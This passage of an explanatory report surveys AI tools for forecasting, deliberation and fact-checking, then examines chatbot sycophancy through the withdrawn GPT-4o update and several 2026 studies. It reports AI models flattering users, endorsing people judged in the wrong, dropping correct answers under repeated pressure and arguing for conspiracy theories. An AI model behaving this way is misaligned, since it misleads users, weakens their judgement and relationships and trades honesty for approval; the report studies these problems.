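The clearest users so far are traders. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and rivals were competing for the rest. Another company, FutureSearch, says its AI has beaten the stock market by 25%. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to publicize their results.

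Traders can act on a forecast themselves, without having to persuade a minister or a manager. They also have good reason to keep it private, so other people benefit mainly when the trading moves a public price.

Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, a question with no obvious market. It put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters could have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can score the answer for 14 years.

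At $8, forecasts become worth buying for much smaller decisions, though a forecast that can't change the decision is still worth nothing. In the earlier example of a late product launch, a forecast that could move the estimate to either 24% or 36% was worth $2,000 to the company. That is less than an internal prediction market would have cost, but far more than the price of an AI forecast.

Cheap forecasts could also help with liquidity. If a sponsor funds an automated market maker on a yes/no question, with Hanson's liquidity setting b at $100, the sponsor can lose at most $69. A trader who learns that the true probability is 75% when the price is 50 cents can expect to make about $13, enough to cover an $8 forecast. At this level of subsidy, the $15.9 million that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund reportedly granted in 2025 would cover about 229,000 questions, compared with 2,300 at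 the level that might attract a human hobbyist. But a sponsor who just wants an answer could buy the $8 forecast directly, so the market is worth the extra money only if people want a public price or a contest between AI systems that disagree.

Alexander gives three reasons why people might accept AI forecasts more readily than human ones. People already expect machines to give precise numbers, a well-known AI brand is easier to cite than an unknown group of superforecasters, and an AI system has not bet on the answer. But he discounted AI forecasts himself when he asked both systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement has put a lot of money and energy into. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. Alexander decided that the question was probably too unlike those on which the systems had performed well, and admitted that this was "a bad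 look".

His reason may be correct, since most tests use short-term questions. But he couldn't tell from the systems' record whether a forecast was bad or just unwelcome. Officials deciding on long-term policy would often have the same problem.

### Drafting statements for a group

The best-known AI system for deliberation is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024. It works with small groups:

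1. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predicted rankings to hold an election among them.
4. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement.

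The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The human mediators were fellow participants, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator.

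Unlike Polis, the election step can choose a draft that a large minority likes least. Suppose three members rank the drafts A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Draft A wins because three of the five prefer it to each alternative. Polis's method would favour something more like B, which everyone ranks first or second. The Habermas Machine depends on the later criticisms to bring the minority's concerns into the final text.

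In the experiments, the researchers recruited the participants, paid for the work and chose the questions. No public body had to use the statements, and there is little public evidence that one has since used the system to make a decision.

Governments have used AI more visibly to summarise large consultations. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents about the area's next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. This saved the organisers some work, but perhaps less than it seems, since one person spending ten seconds on each statement could read all 4,000 in about 11 hours.

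Summaries also introduce mistakes, as vTaiwan's volunteers found. Organisers can reduce the risk by linking each sentence of a summary to the statements it is based on. But faster summaries do not give a ministry that has lost interest a new reason to reply.

### Finding claims and drawing maps

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has built AI tools for itself and other fact-checkers. The software transcribes broadcasts, picks out checkable claims, and looks for repeats of claims that someone has already checked. Full Fact has said that more than 40 organisations in about 30 countries have used it, which is a sizeable share of the field because fact-checking is a small profession.

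Journalists still have to choose which claims to check. Suppose fact-checking software scans 100,000 sentences in a day and 1,000 are worth checking. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces 900 useful alerts and 4,950 useless ones. Ranking the alerts helps, because a newsroom might have time for only a few.

The software fits into a routine that fact-checkers already have, and it saves its users work. That probably explains why it has found users more easily than most of the tools in the earlier histories. But it doesn't bring fact-checks more readers or replace the money that platforms have withdrawn.

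AI can also find the claims in ordinary text, label them as supports or objections and work out how they connect, a task researchers call argument mining. For the resident's letter about closing a street to cars, it would make the 18 decisions that most residents would rather avoid. The resident could write normally and correct the map afterwards, much as Shipman and Marshall recommended.

Small errors add up quickly. If the system gets each decision right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect map of the letter is

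0.95¹⁸ ≈ 40%.

For the Society Library's map of the Diablo Canyon debate, the same error rate would mean nearly 1,200 wrong decisions. Checking each of its 5,862 items for one minute would take about 98 hours, far less than the 8,000 hours it took to build the map. But Jamie Joyce says her AI tools now make maps ten times as large, which would take almost 1,000 hours to check at that rate.

### When the difficult part is the question

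According to the Swift Centre's director, people building AI forecasting tools found that officials wanted help choosing a question more than they wanted a probability. A conference report from Harvard Kennedy School similarly urges forecasters to start with "questions that policymakers actually care about". *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, as well as how likely it is.

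De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in AI forecasters succeeding. He reports that an AI forecaster can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. That speed makes it practical to compare many options, while a human team might have time for one or two. For a recent contest, Preseen's system also read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

AI systems can also suggest questions to forecast. After answering Alexander's question about colds, FutureSearch's system suggested forecasting a smaller reduction by 2035, or comparing the chances of nasal sprays, vaccines and air cleaning. That comparison could be very useful to a donor choosing what to fund. But Alexander had already picked the subject. An official who doesn't know which risks to look at needs help before that point, and the AI system would need information about the office's budget, deadlines and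 powers.

Training an AI system to choose good questions is also much harder than training it to forecast. Researchers can soon score a forecast of next month's oil price, but they have no objective way to judge whether a minister should have been thinking about oil. They could test an AI system's questions by mixing them with questions from staff, without labels, and asking officials to choose which to follow. Six months later, they could check which questions had affected a decision.

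### Forethought's case for new tools

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle rapid AI progress, expects building such tools to become much easier as AI takes over more of the work. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that progress will then be limited by computing power, by how reliably good output can be told from bad, and by whether people adopt and trust the right tools.

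Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five tools. The costs are its rough estimates at 2025 prices.

| Proposed tool | What it would do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Add short corrections to misleading content anywhere on the web | $0.01 to $0.10 for a post the length of a tweet |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Mark misleading persuasion and misquoted sources as people read or write | At least $1 per hour of reading |
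| Reliability tracking | Rate public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises | From a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person rated |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for bias, sycophancy and poor calibration | Not estimated |
| Provenance tracing | Show where a claim came from and how well each source supports it | Not estimated |

The estimate for rhetoric highlighting assumes someone reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page and five AI calls of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per sentence, for a total of three million tokens an hour. The highlighter would be too expensive for most people to leave running, but a publisher could pay to process a text once and share the result with every reader.

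Forethought acknowledges of these tools that "most people won't care enough to proactively seek them out". It suggests several ways around this, and the adoption record supports some better than others.

One way to find users is to build the tool into a platform people already use. Forethought's example is Community Notes, whose large audience supports the idea. But the company that runs the platform can later remove the tool, as Google did with its fact-check labels.

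One approach is to sell these tools to experts who serve everyone else. Few people look at data from weather satellites, but many benefit from better forecasts. The National Hurricane Center's quick adoption of AI models fits this approach. But the approach can fail, as it did at the intelligence agencies, where analysts also advised other people but made little use of crowd forecasts.

One approach is to start with people who have an urgent need. Forethought suggests groups such as journalists, legislative staff and investors. The Czech refugee forecast supports this approach, since ministries needed a number quickly and used it. Checking whether a cited paper supports a claim also looks promising, because the writer who runs the check is spared the embarrassment of a bad citation. This largely avoids the mismatch Grudin described between who does the work and who benefits.

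Forethought suggests selling the public a "guardian angel" against manipulation, which might appeal to people who buy antivirus software. This is probably its weakest suggestion. People generally agree that they don't want viruses, but some don't want their own side's news checked. Someone who enjoys a misleading article may not see the tool's highlights as protection.

Forethought expects a clear record of accuracy to help adoption significantly, particularly for forecasting tools. Some buyers do seem to need such a record, but proof alone may not achieve much. When American cities ran trials of their messages, strong evidence made little difference to which ones they adopted. Organisations that already use forecasts, such as trading firms and insurers, will probably be the easiest to persuade to use AI forecasters.

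Forethought expects people who get poor ratings from a reliability tracker to attack it, set up rival trackers and perhaps sue. Forethought recommends publishing the rating method so that outsiders can check it. This would help an honest reader judge a disputed rating, but a politician would find the rating just as threatening. Companies have shut down prediction markets because the markets forecast problems with a single project, and a public score for everything a person has said would threaten far more people.

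### Trust that arrives too early

Forethought also worries about the opposite of weak demand. People might start relying on a mediocre or biased tool early, and its popularity would make it hard for a better one to replace it, which Forethought calls trust lock-in. The tool could even recommend itself over its rivals.

It is reasonable to worry that people will trust these tools too much, since Grok is already popular as a fact-checker and there is still little good evidence of its accuracy. Forethought's advice to get early versions of tools into use could make the problem worse. Forethought argues that some tool will come first anyway, so people who worry about misplaced trust shouldn't leave that to others. It also suggests that organisations with little money but good incentives could test other people's tools, which should cost less than building their own.

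It is hard to tell from published figures whether any purpose-built tool is nearly as widely used as Grok. FutureSearch is open to the public and Preseen had a waiting list in July 2026, but neither appears to have published how many people use its forecasts. Forethought's five tools are proposals, so they have no users, though early versions of some parts exist. The numbers that are easy to find, such as Metaculus's 274 bots and Bowling Green's million votes, mostly count contributors. Grant-makers could fill part of this gap by requiring the projects they fund to report how many people return after a month and which decisions the tool informed.

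## Whether people choose an AI that corrects them

People could ignore unwelcome results from the older tools, as managers did with pessimistic forecasts. Very liberal readers were less keen on a newsletter that came with fact-checks. An AI assistant can keep users like these by agreeing with them. An AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when that makes it less accurate, is called sycophancy.

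### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a model that predicts text into a chatbot:

1. OpenAI trains the model on examples of good replies, written by people or by other models.
2. The model writes its own replies to a prompt.
3. A set of reward signals scores each reply. Some measure whether the reply is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.
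4. OpenAI adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring replies and less likely to write low-scoring ones.

If users click "thumbs up" slightly more often when a reply agrees with them, repeating the last three steps will teach the model to agree more, even if nobody at the company wants that. Users also tend to click before they find out whether the advice was good.

Suppose a user insists on something false. A reply that agrees would get a thumbs up from 90% of users, and a correction would get one from 60%. The accuracy signal gives the correction 1 point and the agreement 0. If approval has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, the average scores are

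correction: (1 − w) + 0.6w

agreement: 0.9w.

The agreeing reply scores higher only when w, the weight on approval, is above about 0.77, so a modest weight on accuracy is enough to prevent this. But if the user asks whether they were right to walk out of a friend's wedding, there is no agreed answer to check, so both replies score 0.5 on accuracy. The agreeing reply then scores higher for any positive weight on approval.

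This suggests that sycophancy will be worst on personal questions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites research on tens of thousands of real conversations that found sycophancy most often in relationship advice.

### The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

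The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April.

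User feedback therefore helped both to launch the flattering version and to end it. People may enjoy one flattering reply but object once they notice that the chatbot praises everything. If so, a short trial will make flattery look more popular than it is.

### What flattery does to people in the wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions in which people described something they had done or were considering. The models endorsed these actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

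The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had thought them wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much endorsement changed their responses on seven-point scales, compared with criticism.

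| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Half of the participants who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

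Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They reported 6% to 9% more trust in the endorsing AI and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not change its effect on their judgement.

The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, which may have made people more apologetic. Willingness to return is also only a stated intention.

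Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal choices, many of them questionable, such as neglecting sleep. By the end, those with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

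### How sycophantic the models of 2026 are

Newer models still flatter users, but the problem doesn't seem to be getting worse. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Fable 5.1. Each message described a decision and said which way the user was leaning. On average across the messages, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

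Instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, with and without extra instructions.

| Instruction | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when a user kept pushing another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

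By default, the model gave up many correct answers it could have kept. Models also differ widely in how well they resist pressure. In Hedrih (2026), *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, seven models faced a user who kept repeating a false claim, such as that a square has five sides. The most resistant model affirmed the claim in 0.08% of its replies, and the least resistant did so in 12.3%.

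Sycophantic advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people tasks such as investing some money or estimating a tax bill, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, which raised 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. These conversations shrank the gap between the final choices of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth compared with people who had no chat, though most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the gap to widen. Participants' answers to questions with a correct solution also became more accurate.

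Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and discount it while still learning from the facts in the reply. Flattery could still do harm, since a more sycophantic version of the chatbot left the gap almost unchanged. Their results are more encouraging than those of Cheng and colleagues partly because they compared the chatbot with no advice at all. The type of question probably mattered too. A chatbot can explain a tax schedule to someone who has misread it, but it usually gets only one side's account of a quarrel.

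### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI can also change the minds of people who firmly disagree with it at first. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence in a three-round conversation. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was still there two months later.

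In June 2026 *Science* warned readers about problems with the paper's data. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, which reduce the main sample to 2,044 people but still show a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

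The method works on politically charged beliefs too. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election, and those with the strongest beliefs changed the most. A study described in ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* found a lasting effect on antisemitic beliefs. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging.

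Most of the effect seems to come from the facts the AI presents. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 people, using GPT-5.2 in one experiment, and removed possible causes one at a time. The effect survived when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or replaced it with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or argument. A chatbot can therefore change people's minds without flattering them, at least if they are already listening.

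### When people can choose

These experiments don't test whether believers would choose to listen, because the researchers recruited and paid the participants. For *Just the Facts*, they advertised a 17.5-minute study on a research recruitment site. In the second experiment, only 26 of the 929 people who otherwise qualified dropped out before giving a final rating. This suggests that believers can tolerate being contradicted, but they had already agreed to take part in a paid study.

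Even if talking to an AI greatly weakens a false belief, it does little for the public when few believers choose to do it. If confidence in the belief falls by 16 points among those who talk to the AI, but only one believer in 20 does so, the average fall among all believers is 0.8 points. Fact-checks had much the same problem reaching the people who needed them. Many people ask Grok to check posts on X, but asking about a post they already doubt is easier than asking about a belief they hold.

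None of these conspiracy experiments measured how many believers would choose the conversation over an equally well-paid alternative. Researchers could offer people a choice between discussing their theory and discussing cats and dogs, for the same pay and the same length of time, then see who chose the theory and how much their beliefs changed.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with each of three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then pick which to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic AI. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The neutral AI may have been unusually cold, though, because the researchers used a second AI step to remove any affirming language. They also didn't offer an ordinary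 chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that flattered users an ordinary amount with one that flattered them more. After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, knowing that their choice might count. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more flattering one again, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They could also say which tasks they wanted AI help with, but could not refuse it altogether.

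These two results are compatible if people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. Naveed and Fain's experiments, with about 400 people in total, fit this too. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the default, but didn't rate the more flattering versions higher than the default.

The average also hides differences between users. In interviews for *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, one participant complained that the chatbots were "too pro-me". Others valued the validation, often because they had nobody else to talk to.

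How much people like an AI is a poor guide to its honesty, even when it isn't agreeing with them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could shift people's beliefs in either direction. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy found the AI more informative and came away trusting AI more.

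### Where competition leads

Cheng and colleagues expect competition to keep chatbots sycophantic. Users prefer flattering replies and say they would return for more, so a company that cuts flattery risks losing customers. The best evidence for this view is that all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison were sycophantic, and that OpenAI released its GPT-4o update partly because the users who tried it liked it. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring sycophancy tests before a model is released.

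A more hopeful view is that customers with money or important decisions at stake will pay for accuracy, and everyone else will benefit because companies build their public chatbots on the same models. Traders already pay for accurate forecasts and find out fairly quickly when one is wrong. Some evidence also suggests that companies can attract users without adding flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again when it ran on GPT-5.2 than when it ran on the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 also almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. In those experiments, telling other models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories.

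But nobody has shown that demand from paying customers has made public chatbots less sycophantic. A company could also sell an accurate version to banks and offer the public an agreeable one, without training a second model. In Naveed and Fain's tests, one model's accuracy under pressure ranged from 8.7% to 81.9% depending on its instructions. Outsiders could check for such a difference by putting the same pressure on the business and consumer versions of each model.

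The evidence so far doesn't support the fear that competition is making chatbots steadily more flattering, but it gives little reason to expect flattery to disappear. Pressure for accuracy is probably strongest when users can check the answers. An investor who loses money on a flattering forecast has a reason to switch to another AI system, while someone whose chatbot wrongly took their side in a quarrel may never find out it was wrong.
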